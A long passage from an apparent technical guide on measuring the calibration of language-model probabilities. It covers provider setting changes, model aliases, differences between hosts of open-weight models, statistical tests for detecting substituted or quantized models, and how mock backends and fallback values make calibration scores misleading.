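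**Reasoning effort.** Kimi K3 currently accepts only the highest effort, so Inspect changes every other level to "max". Meta's Muse Spark always reasons, so Inspect ignores a request for "none" and gives a warning. A developer who requests low effort from three models to compare them fairly might therefore get far more reasoning from one of them, which can change both the answers and the stated probabilities.

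**Logprobs.** When a tool requests logprobs from Muse Spark through Inspect, Inspect drops the request with a warning, and the model still answers. If the tool is programmed to request a stated probability whenever logprobs are missing, it will do so for every question. Any recalibration it then applies was meant for token probabilities, not stated ones. For example, temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers an overconfident token probability of 0.95 to 0.81. If the model's stated 0.95 was already well calibrated, the same correction would make it 14 percentage points too low.

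**Answer format.** Some tools get a structured answer by forcing the model to call a function with a field for "yes" or "no". Meta's API doesn't allow this, and DeepSeek's doesn't while the model is reasoning. In both cases, Inspect lets the model decide whether to call the function. The model may then answer in ordinary text, which the parser either handles differently or doesn't handle at all.

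**Model names.** DeepSeek retired the names deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp on 10 September 2026. Requests that use those names still work, but they now go to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A developer who fitted a recalibration to one of the old models in August and never changed the model name is now applying it to a different model.

Other names are aliases, which a provider points at a model of its choice. According to OpenAI's changelog, "gpt-5.6" points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family, and "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released new versions of "chat-latest" on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and recommends a regular model for production instead. A calibration test of the 5 May version would have been three versions out of date by mid-August. A dated name such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 avoids this problem until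 the provider retires that model.

**Refusals.** Anthropic runs classifiers, separate checks that can decline a request, on its Claude 5 models. If a developer turns on model fallback, Anthropic passes a declined request to another Claude model within the same call, for example from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Model fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. With the same configuration on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the developer receives the refusal. Model fallback is different from a fallback value, which is a default probability that no model produced.

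Model fallback affects some subjects much more than others, because classifiers decline requests according to their content. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 about dangerous pathogens go to the second model. Its answers each carry a probability of 90%, but only 60% are correct. These 50 answers add at most 0.015 to the ECE of the whole test (5% of the answers times a gap of 0.30), so the developer may not notice the overconfidence. But a user who asks only about these pathogens gets probabilities that are 30 percentage points too high.

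Meta's refusals are harder to detect. If Meta's content policy blocks a prompt, Inspect records this in a standard form, but a refusal the model writes itself looks like any other reply. Meta also restricts a customer's access after repeated violations. While access is restricted, streamed requests return a refusal to every prompt, including harmless yes/no questions.

### A capability check at start-up

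All of these changes are easier to deal with before a run than after it. A capability check sends a few test requests at start-up and stops the run if the provider doesn't return what the elicitation method needs. It could work as follows:

1. The developer records the settings used in the calibration test: the exact model name, interface and version, reasoning effort, output format, elicitation method, number of alternatives and temperature.
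2. The tool sends some easy questions with exactly these settings. A free-text greeting isn't enough, because GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for free text and none for structured output.
3. For token probabilities, the tool checks that the reply has logprobs at the position of the answer, with as many alternatives as it requested. A success code from the server doesn't show this. For stated probabilities, it checks that the parser finds a number between 0 and 1.
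4. The tool compares the model name in the reply with the expected one, and checks that model fallback is off.
5. If the method depends on temperature, the tool tests whether the setting has any effect.
6. If a check fails, or the software between the tool and the provider logs a warning about a dropped setting, the tool stops and names the missing feature. It doesn't try another elicitation method.

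The fifth step needs a question with many possible answers. The tool can ask ten times, at temperature 0, for a random number from 1 to 10. The answers should be nearly identical. If they vary widely, the provider is probably ignoring the setting. If the provider ignores it and the model returns its most common number half the time, all ten answers will be that number only about once in 1,000 tests, so a false pass is unlikely. But some models return one number much more often than that, and the test can't detect an ignored temperature in a model that almost always returns 7.

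Step 4 also has a limit, because the model name in Microsoft's example replies is sometimes dated, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and sometimes just "gpt-5". A matching short name doesn't rule out a new version, so the developer still has to follow the provider's announcements.

A list of what each model supports is simpler than a test request and can catch obvious mistakes. For example, the list for the GPT-5 series that a user shares in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that, of the four GPT-5.2 models at the top, only the standard one accepts effort "none". But a list goes out of date with every release. LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many providers, recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names starting with "gpt-5". When GPT-6 Astra came out, older versions of LiteLLM left the temperature in the request, and OpenAI rejected it. A test request avoids this problem because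 it relies on the provider's current behaviour instead of the model's name.

Access can change suddenly, as it did when Google's users lost logprobs overnight, and the start-up check can't detect a change during a long run. The tool should therefore repeat steps 3 and 4 on every reply. It should also store the elicitation method, model name and reasoning effort with each probability, so that the developer can separate answers from before and after a change.

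A service with users waiting may not be able to stop. It could still return the answer and leave the probability empty. The receiving program can then detect the empty field and send the case to a person, which a number from an untested method wouldn't trigger. Meanwhile, the developer can look for a model that still returns logprobs or switch to stated probabilities. Either change requires a new calibration test.

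## One open-weight model served by several hosts

A developer who loses logprobs on a closed model can often get them from an open-weight one, and several hosts may offer the same model. The probabilities can change between hosts even though the model's name stays the same. Suppose a tool applies temperature scaling with T = 2, fitted on one host, and accepts claims whose scaled probability is above 0.70. A raw probability of 0.90 from that host becomes 0.75, so the tool accepts the claim. If a second host returns 0.80 for the same claim, the scaled probability is 0.67 and the tool rejects it.

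### Why hosts return different probabilities

Many hosts save money through quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster. But rounding the weights changes the logits, and therefore the probabilities. If the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

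The host also turns the user's messages into the text the model reads. If it uses a different chat template or adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), the model answers a different prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. Kim and Kang's experiments suggest that such changes can alter token probabilities a lot, although the experiments varied the prompts directly and did not compare hosts.

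If a request omits the temperature or the maximum reply length, the host's default applies. A different default temperature changes how often each answer is sampled, and a short length limit can cut off a reply before the answer.

Even a single host doesn't return the same logprobs every time. Its servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. If they keep three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Successive requests may also run on different graphics processors (GPUs). When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around a steady average. Such small changes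 rarely matter for a clear answer, but they can flip a near-tie between "Yes" and "No" even at temperature 0. In a reasoning model, they can also change an early word and with it the rest of the reasoning.

Software faults are another cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B always dropped the space at the start of a reply. A parser that expects the space would miss the answer.

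Finally, the host may run a different model from the one requested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two motives for this. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and a less busy one can take over when the requested model is overloaded.

### Differences between hosts and gateways

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests on to hosts, using request logs, price lists and speed measurements from October to December 2025. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the official price, but speed, context length and error handling varied much more. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others.

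Some providers returned a success code with an empty reply or an error message. If a tool uses a default probability when it can't read an answer, it could mistake either response for an unreadable answer and insert the default.

AI Ping can also choose a provider for each request. On about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, this cut the cost by 37.8% compared with official prices, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. With such routing, the mix of hosts can change with price and load, so a calibration test describes only the mix in use at the time. The study did not check the models' weights or compare the quality of their answers. The company behind AI Ping employs several of the study's authors and has an interest in showing that routing saves money.

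Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested whether gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface, deliver the model a customer asks for. They wrote 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and asked 24 models each question 12 times through the official APIs. They used the replies to train a classifier for each model, with features such as correctness, length, formatting and the number of reasoning steps. They then asked each question five times per model at ten commercial gateways, which gave 275 replies per model and gateway. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier attributed to the requested model.

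| Model | Official API | Gateways tested | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 97% | 6 | 58% | 97% |

A share of 13% strongly suggests that the gateway was mostly using another model. A share of 70% or 80% is harder to interpret, because the gateway may have sent some requests to another model, or it may have added a system prompt that changed the style and length the classifier relies on. The models are also closed, so the study shows what an intermediary can do to a request but doesn't measure how much hosts of an open-weight model differ.

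### A two-sample test on the replies

With an open-weight model, an auditor can compare a host with the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 short Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. She collects about ten replies per prompt from the host and ten from the published weights on her own hardware, with the same settings.
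3. She compares replies to the same prompt in pairs and computes the share of positions at which both have the same character.
4. She averages this share over pairs from the reference, pairs from the host and mixed pairs. The distance between the two sources is the reference average plus the host average, minus twice the mixed average.
5. She shuffles all the replies into two random groups and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the sources differ.

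Suppose the averages are 0.20 for the reference, 0.21 for the host and 0.19 for mixed pairs. The distance is 0.20 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.03. If both sources were the same, the three averages would be nearly equal and the distance close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

The test takes about 250 calls to the host and doesn't use logprobs, but it needs replies from a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor has to run the weights or pay someone reliable to run them. An auditor who only wants to know whether something has changed can use earlier replies from the same host instead.

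In simulations, Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. The median power was 77.4% for quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

They then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model at a particular host, in the summer of 2024. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as the reference, so ordinary 16-bit serving would not count as a deviation. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights:

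| Host | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, the output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper reports that no host saw the results before publication. The figures are more than two years old, so they are more useful as evidence that hosts can differ than as a guide to choosing one.

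The test can miss a host that replaces the model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from an 8-bit model and the rest from the original, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance. Formatting can also cause false alarms. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, the test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint every time because the missing space in its replies shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

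### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that asks the host each question only once:

1. The auditor takes 100 ordinary user prompts and gets one reply to each from the host.
2. She runs the published weights on her own hardware and generates 100 replies to each prompt with the same settings.
3. She scores every reply, including the host's, with the reference model. For each token, she finds its rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the natural logarithm and averages the results. A reply whose tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores ln 3 / 4 = 0.27.
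4. For each prompt, she computes the share of reference replies that score lower than the host's reply, breaking ties at random. If the host's reply scores higher than 83 of the 100, its position is 0.83.
5. She tests whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is as likely to land in one part of the reference range as in another. About ten of the 100 positions should then be above 0.9. If 30 are, the host is choosing unlikely words too often. To measure the overall departure from an even spread, the auditor sorts the n positions from lowest (r₁) to highest (rₙ) and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

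ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

She concludes that the models differ if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time with identical models.

The test takes 100 calls to the host and 10,000 replies from the local model. The auditor needs the weights and their token probabilities, so the test doesn't work for closed models. A dishonest host would find it hard to recognise the test and switch to the real model, because the test uses everyday prompts and never repeats one.

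Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests by simulating hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of their requests to a quantized model. The table gives each test's average power over that range.

| Quantized model | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
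| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests use a 5% threshold, so a power of 0.049 means the rank-based test did no better than chance. A host could serve 8-bit versions of Mistral or Gemma and pass. Zhu and colleagues didn't try the test against a host that knows how the test works.

At live hosts, the rank-based test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma at Nebius in 31% and Mistral at Hugging Face in 19%, which Zhu and colleagues don't count as significant. When they ran the same models on another type of GPU, the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials, so a change of GPU is unlikely to explain the Llama results.

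Other methods also detect a different model more easily than a quantized one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares logits and allows false alarms in fewer than one in 100,000 requests. It detected 42% to 99% of individual requests served by a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those served in an 8-bit format. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detection of 4-bit models depends on both the model and the test questions.

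Passing or failing a test does not establish whether a host's probabilities are calibrated. The replies may differ in wording while the probability of "Yes" barely changes. On a coding task, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

### Logprobs as evidence

Cai and colleagues conclude that logprobs are the strongest evidence an auditor can get from software alone, but that they aren't accurate enough to prove which model a host is running. Logprobs respond to small changes in the weights that hardly affect the text or the accuracy. For example, converting Llama 3 8B to an 8-bit format lowered its MMLU score from 62.8% to 62.3%, and classifiers trained to tell the replies of 8-bit models from those of the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

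However, logprobs also vary for harmless reasons. In a controlled test, Cai and colleagues found that the same models' logprobs varied with the serving software and the GPU. They also sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with decoding set to always choose the most likely token. The hosts' replies never matched the local ones exactly. An auditor who demands identical logprobs would therefore accuse honest hosts. A dishonest host can also withhold logprobs, or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

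To reduce random variation, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" about ten times, ask for one token of output and average the logprob of each possible token. They then compare these averages with those from another endpoint or an earlier date, using random shuffles as in the two-sample test. In experiments on five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. But it can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, because both can shift the averages.

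They used this approach to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The causes are therefore unknown, and so is the effect on calibration.

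When a host doesn't return logprobs, an auditor can estimate the probabilities by sending the same restricted prompt many times and counting how often each reply appears, as *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does. Because these estimates come from sampling, detecting small differences takes many calls.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced throughput by less than 3%. This approach works only if the host offers it, and the user must trust the hardware maker.

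### What quantization does to calibration

Studies of quantized models measure accuracy much more often than they directly measure calibration. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites three earlier studies of confidence in quantized models. Two of them measured the change in calibration error and reached different conclusions.

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) compared models of up to 13 billion parameters before and after 4-bit quantization on six sets of common-sense questions. Calibration error generally rose. It went from 37.8 to 41.9 percentage points for LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. It fell in some cases, such as by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ. Answers that the original model gave with low confidence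 changed most, so these may be the least stable when a host quantizes a model.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of five models on five datasets and called the effect on calibration "generally minor", though its direction varied. Calibration error stayed the same or rose in the two Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral 7B. The 8-bit version of Llama 2 7B was consistently better calibrated than the original, but the 4-bit version was better on some datasets and worse on others.

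A model's accuracy can also fall a lot while its calibration changes little. When Singh and Sajjad used the 4-bit Llama 2 to detect toxic comments, its accuracy fell by 14% and its average confidence by 13%, so the gap between them may have changed little.

The two studies used different quantization methods and mostly different models, which may explain why they disagree. Both read token probabilities from older, fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about stated probabilities or large reasoning models. A developer can probably correct much of the damage by recalibrating on the quantized version. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* reports that the third study, by Liu and colleagues (2025), successfully recalibrated quantized models.

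These measurements come from models that the researchers quantized themselves. The studies of live hosts measured text, logprobs, speed or price, not calibration. A calibration difference between two hosts of the same model is therefore an inference, and its usual size is unknown. The inference is reasonable because some hosts return different text and quantization can change calibration in either direction.

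A developer can measure the difference for her own tool by sending the same questions with known answers to both hosts and comparing the hosts' Brier scores and ECEs. She should also run the questions twice on one host to see how much the scores vary when the host stays the same.

### What to record with a calibration result

A calibration result for "Llama 3.1 8B" is incomplete, because the name doesn't identify what produced the probabilities. The record should include:

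- the exact model version, including labels such as "Instruct" or "Thinking" and any release date in the name
- the host and, if requests go through a gateway, the route
- the numerical precision, or "undisclosed" if the host doesn't state it
- the settings recorded for the start-up check, together with the full prompt, any system prompt and the length limit
- the dates of the first and last request.

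If a gateway chooses among hosts, the developer should choose one host and turn off automatic switching. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, does this when it records a reference model through the OpenRouter gateway. If the host can vary, the developer should record which host produced each answer so that they can score each host separately.

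## Mock backends and how their answers hide miscalibration

A record of the host and its settings is only useful if a model answered. While developers build a tool, they often run it against a mock backend, which returns made-up answers, because a mock is fast and free and needs no API key. The tool still returns probabilities in its usual format, so their Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) look like results for a model. Some made-up answers even score as perfectly calibrated. A live run can have the same problem on a smaller scale if the tool inserts a default probability whenever a call fails.

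### What mock backends return

Many mock backends return fixed text. The one in EvalScope's *Custom Model Evaluation*, a guide to connecting models to a testing program, returns "Default output from mockllm/model" for every prompt unless the developer supplies other text. Inspect's mockllm has the same default and also accepts a series of prepared outputs. *Fake LLM* in langchain-contrib, an add-on to the LangChain library, returns "foo" by default, but the developer can assign replies to exact prompts or list replies to return in order.

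Judge LLM's Mock Provider returns the expected answer from the test case. If the test file gives "The answer is 4" as the correct reply to "What is 2+2?", the mock returns that sentence, so it is always right. The documentation recommends this mock for checking test cases and scoring rules, and advises against using it to judge prompts or response quality.

Some mocks also return numbers that normally come from a model's output probabilities. zeph-llm (2026), a Rust library that connects programs to several providers, lets a developer set a fixed entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The mock then returns that value, such as 0.9, for every question, so the developer can set it above or below a threshold and check what the program does. *mock.rs*, a source file in the Rust library harn_vm, lets a prepared reply include logprobs as well as text.

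harn_vm's mock can produce misleading answers when it has no prepared reply. If the request includes a function for the model to call, the mock calls it and fills each required field with a placeholder: 0.0 for a number, "false" for a true-or-false field and an empty string for text. A yes/no tool that collects its answers this way would get "false" with a probability of 0.0, which looks like a very confident "no". If the request has no function, the mock returns a sentence such as "Mock response to 14-word prompt:", followed by the first 100 characters of the prompt. A parser that reads the first number as a percentage would read this example as 14%.

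Other mocks return random answers. Kerb, a Python library, has a mode that picks each reply at random from the developer's list. LM Evaluation Harness is EleutherAI's program for testing models. Its documentation page *LM Base Class* says every backend must be able to return a possible answer's logprob and whether the model would have produced that answer by always choosing the most likely token. The harness includes a dummy model that returns made-up values for both. In the 2025 source code, this model gives each answer a random logprob between −1 and 0, and returns "lol" when a task calls for text.

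Recorded mocks replay answers that a live model gave earlier. harn_vm can save live replies, including their logprobs, and load them later. The LM Evaluation Harness has a cache that returns a stored answer if there is one and otherwise calls the model.

Simulated mocks calculate each answer by a rule. Genkit's *Function mockModel* describes a mock for JavaScript programs in which the developer writes a function that produces the reply. The function can read the request, so it could look up the question in a list of true probabilities and return a number with a known error.

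### What a mock can test

Mocks are good at finding faults in the code around the model, because the developer knows in advance what the tool should return. These prepared replies test faults described in earlier sections:

| Reply from the mock | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of −0.693 for "Yes", −1.897 for "yes" and −1.609 for "No" | 0.76 | 0.71: the parser missed "yes"; 0.65: the tool didn't normalize |
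| "No", with 90% confidence | 0.10 for the event | 0.90: the tool stored confidence in the answer as the event probability |
| "Yes", with an empty list of logprobs | No probability | 0.50: the tool inserted a fallback value |
| An error for too many requests | Another attempt, then a recorded failure | Any number: the tool hid the failure |

To test scoring code, you need prepared probabilities paired with prepared outcomes. For the ten answers scored by hand at the beginning, the code should return a Brier score of 0.218, an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.85.

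To test error handling, a developer can make harn_vm return particular errors, such as an overloaded server or a rate limit with a recommended waiting time. zeph-llm can delay a reply or return a series of errors before the first normal answer. LangWatch's *Mocks*, a guide to testing AI agents, recommends simulating time-outs and rate limits and giving mock data the same structure as real responses.

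This advice is hard to follow completely, because a mock returns what its developer expects a provider to return. A mock that includes logprobs in every structured reply wouldn't have revealed that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list. zeph-llm's mock and Kerb both ignore the temperature and other generation settings, so a tool that sends these settings can pass every test against either one and then fail on its first live call to a provider that now rejects them.

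Mock backends can't test a model's calibration, because calibration depends on how the model's own probabilities compare with what turns out to be true. If the answers are fixed, random or simulated, the probabilities come from the developer or a random number generator, so the score doesn't measure the model. Recorded answers come from a model, but they can't show how it answers now.

### Constant and random answers

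Suppose a mock returns a probability of 0.5 for every question, and the correct answer to half of the test questions is "yes". All the probabilities fall into one bin, where the average probability and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.25, because every probability is 0.5 away from its outcome.

More generally, if a mock always returns c and a share b of the answers is "yes", then

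ECE = |c − b| and Brier score = b(1 − b) + (c − b)².

The ECE is zero whenever c equals b. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show that a calibrated classifier needn't be accurate. A constant answer can also get a good Brier score. If only 5% of the correct answers are "yes", a constant 0.05 scores 0.0475. A developer should therefore compare a tool's Brier score with b(1 − b), the score of the best constant answer on the same questions.

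A developer can easily create a constant mock by accident. For example, if a yes/no tool runs against EvalScope's mock, the tool's parser finds no answer in "Default output from mockllm/model". If the tool replaces unreadable answers with 0.5, every question gets 0.5, and on a balanced set the test reports perfect calibration.

For multiple-choice questions, *JUCAL* (2026) describes a way to reach an ECE of zero without changing any answers. It replaces the top option's probability with the model's overall accuracy and gives the other options smaller random probabilities. Every top answer then has the same confidence, so the confidence no longer helps anyone find the mistakes.

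A constant high confidence also scores well on easy questions. If a test attaches a fixed confidence of 0.95 to the correct answers from Judge LLM's mock, the ECE is only 0.05.

Random answers can have a low calibration error. If the harness's dummy model gives "yes" and "no" each a random logprob between −1 and 0, the normalized probability of "yes" always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, these probabilities are never far from the observed frequency of 0.5, even though they have nothing to do with the questions. The expected ECE is about 0.08, lower than that of most models in the ConfidenceBench table, although that benchmark uses four-option questions. The Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 0.5.

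A random mock's ECE depends on the range of its numbers. One that returns only 0.9 or 0.1 has an ECE of 0.40 on the same questions. AUROC detects both mocks because it is about 0.5 for any answers unrelated to the outcomes.

### Outcomes drawn from the mock's own probabilities

AUROC doesn't help if the outcomes are made up as well. Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate a reliability diagram before she has any real data. Her script picks a probability for each question, such as 0.8, and then randomly generates the outcome using that probability, so about 80% of the questions given 0.8 come true. With enough questions, the diagram follows the diagonal whatever probabilities the script picks.

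Xia and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how good such scores can be. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used that chance to mark ten answers per question as right or wrong. They then scored four artificial sources of confidence:

| Confidence in each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
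| The chance used to draw the results | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1, drawn at random with the question's chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second row is the developer's demonstration. Its Brier score matches the theory, since a question with chance p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All three measures look good, although this source gives every answer to a question the same confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. The scores alone don't show this problem, so someone has to check where the outcomes came from.

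The first row shows the scores of a mock that copies the answer key and reports complete certainty. A perfect score is suspicious, but an ECE of 0.01 with an AUROC of 0.83 could easily pass for a good model's results.

### Recorded answers

Recorded answers with real outcomes can measure calibration, but only for the model, prompt and settings used to record them. Suppose a developer records 1,000 answers in March. Each has a probability of 0.80, and 80% of them are correct, so the ECE is 0. In September, the provider points the same model name to a new version, whose answers each have a probability of 0.95 but are still correct 80% of the time. The live tool now has an ECE of 0.15, while the test on recorded answers still gives 0.

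How well a recording protects against this depends on how the software matches it to a request. harn_vm names each saved file after a code calculated from the model name, the messages and the system prompt. The old file no longer matches if the developer changes the prompt, but if she changes only the temperature or the reasoning effort, the software still loads the answer produced with the old settings. The file also has no field for the recording date.

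The LM Evaluation Harness cache looks up answers by request type and content, but not by model name. A developer who switches models but keeps the same cache file could therefore get the old model's answers under the new model's name.

Recordings can also distort the sampling frequency. harn_vm saves one file per distinct request, so if a tool sends the same question ten times while recording, each reply overwrites the one before. On replay, all ten requests load the last reply, so that reply's sampling frequency is 1. The harness avoids this by bypassing its cache when the model samples text at random.

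harn_vm can also keep a list of recorded replies. The recorder stores these without their prompts, and the mock returns them in order. If the developer inserts a question near the start of the test, it gets the answer recorded for the next question, and every later question is shifted in the same way. The probabilities are still real outputs of the model, but they belong to other questions.

Recordings are still useful for developing the scoring code. A developer who fixes a mistake in her ECE calculation can rescore the March answers without paying for new ones, as long as she labels the result as being from March.

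### When failed calls become 0.5

A fallback value mixes mock answers into a live run. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". For each one, it gives "yes" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often, and it is right 70% of the time. Of the questions with 0.9, 70% turn out "yes", and of those with 0.1, 30% do. Both groups are off by 0.20, so the ECE is 0.20. The Brier score is

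0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Now suppose that 40% of the calls fail at random and the tool records 0.5 for each. Half of these questions have the answer "yes", so this group has no gap. The ECE drops to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The Brier score stays at 0.25, because 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. The more often the tool fails, the better calibrated it looks:

| Share of failed calls | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
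|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model hasn't improved, and still only 70% of the answers at 0.9 come true. AUROC falls, but only by 0.03 when 40% of the calls are lost, and a developer could mistake that drop for chance.

The Brier score stays the same only because the live answers happen to score as badly as a constant 0.5. If the model were right 80% of the time, a 40% failure rate would worsen its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.20 but improve its ECE from 0.10 to 0.06. If it were right only 60% of the time, the failures would improve both scores.

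A default of 0.5 can also make calibration look worse. If only 10% of the events in a test happen, the group at 0.5 is off by 0.40. The same can happen on a balanced set if failures aren't random, for example if long questions fail more often because they exceed a length limit and the answer to them is usually "no". The ECE then depends partly on how often requests fail.

### Replaced answers in published tests

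Researchers also replace missing values, and a replacement does less harm when they report it. Zollo and colleagues compared their method, which calibrates from agreement between two answers, with stated probabilities. When a model didn't write its confidence in a readable form, they used the average of its readable confidences on the test set. They report how often this happened with each of the ten prompts they tried, from 0.7% to 1.9% of the time, and 0.8% for the prompt they chose. The ECEs were around 0.2, so these replacements can't have changed them much.

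They also point out that the replacement favours stated probabilities, because a tool in use doesn't have a whole test set of answers to average. A reply without a final answer in the required format counted as wrong.

The effect of filling in such an average depends on which numbers are averaged. In the example above, the model's confidence in its own answer is always 0.9, so the average is also 0.9. Substituting it for missing values leaves the ECE at 0.20, as long as the affected answers are right as often as the rest. But half the probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and half are 0.1, so filling in their average would insert 0.5, the default that makes the model look better calibrated than it is.

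ConfidenceBench, described earlier, counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time on average, so this confidence is calibrated, and a model that is badly calibrated when it answers can lower its ECE by refusing more often. The Brier score limits this advantage because a random guess scores much worse than the best models' answers. The rule is reasonable for comparing models by Brier score, but ECE should be reported with the number of refusals.

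### Using a simulated mock to check the test

A simulated mock can show whether a calibration test works. The developer creates questions with known probabilities, draws outcomes from those probabilities, and has the mock return either the true probabilities or distorted ones. The test should accept the true probabilities and reject the distorted ones. The outcomes can be simulated because the developer is checking the test rather than a model.

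0DIN's *Mock LLM* applies the same idea to a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in models. One mode always gives safe replies, another always gives unsafe ones, and the default mixes the two. A scanner that gives the unsafe mode a good score is faulty.

For calibration, suppose that half of the questions have a 0.7 chance of "yes" and the other half a 0.3 chance. The expected scores are:

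| What the mock returns for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3, the true probabilities | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, overconfident | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 and 0.45, underconfident | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
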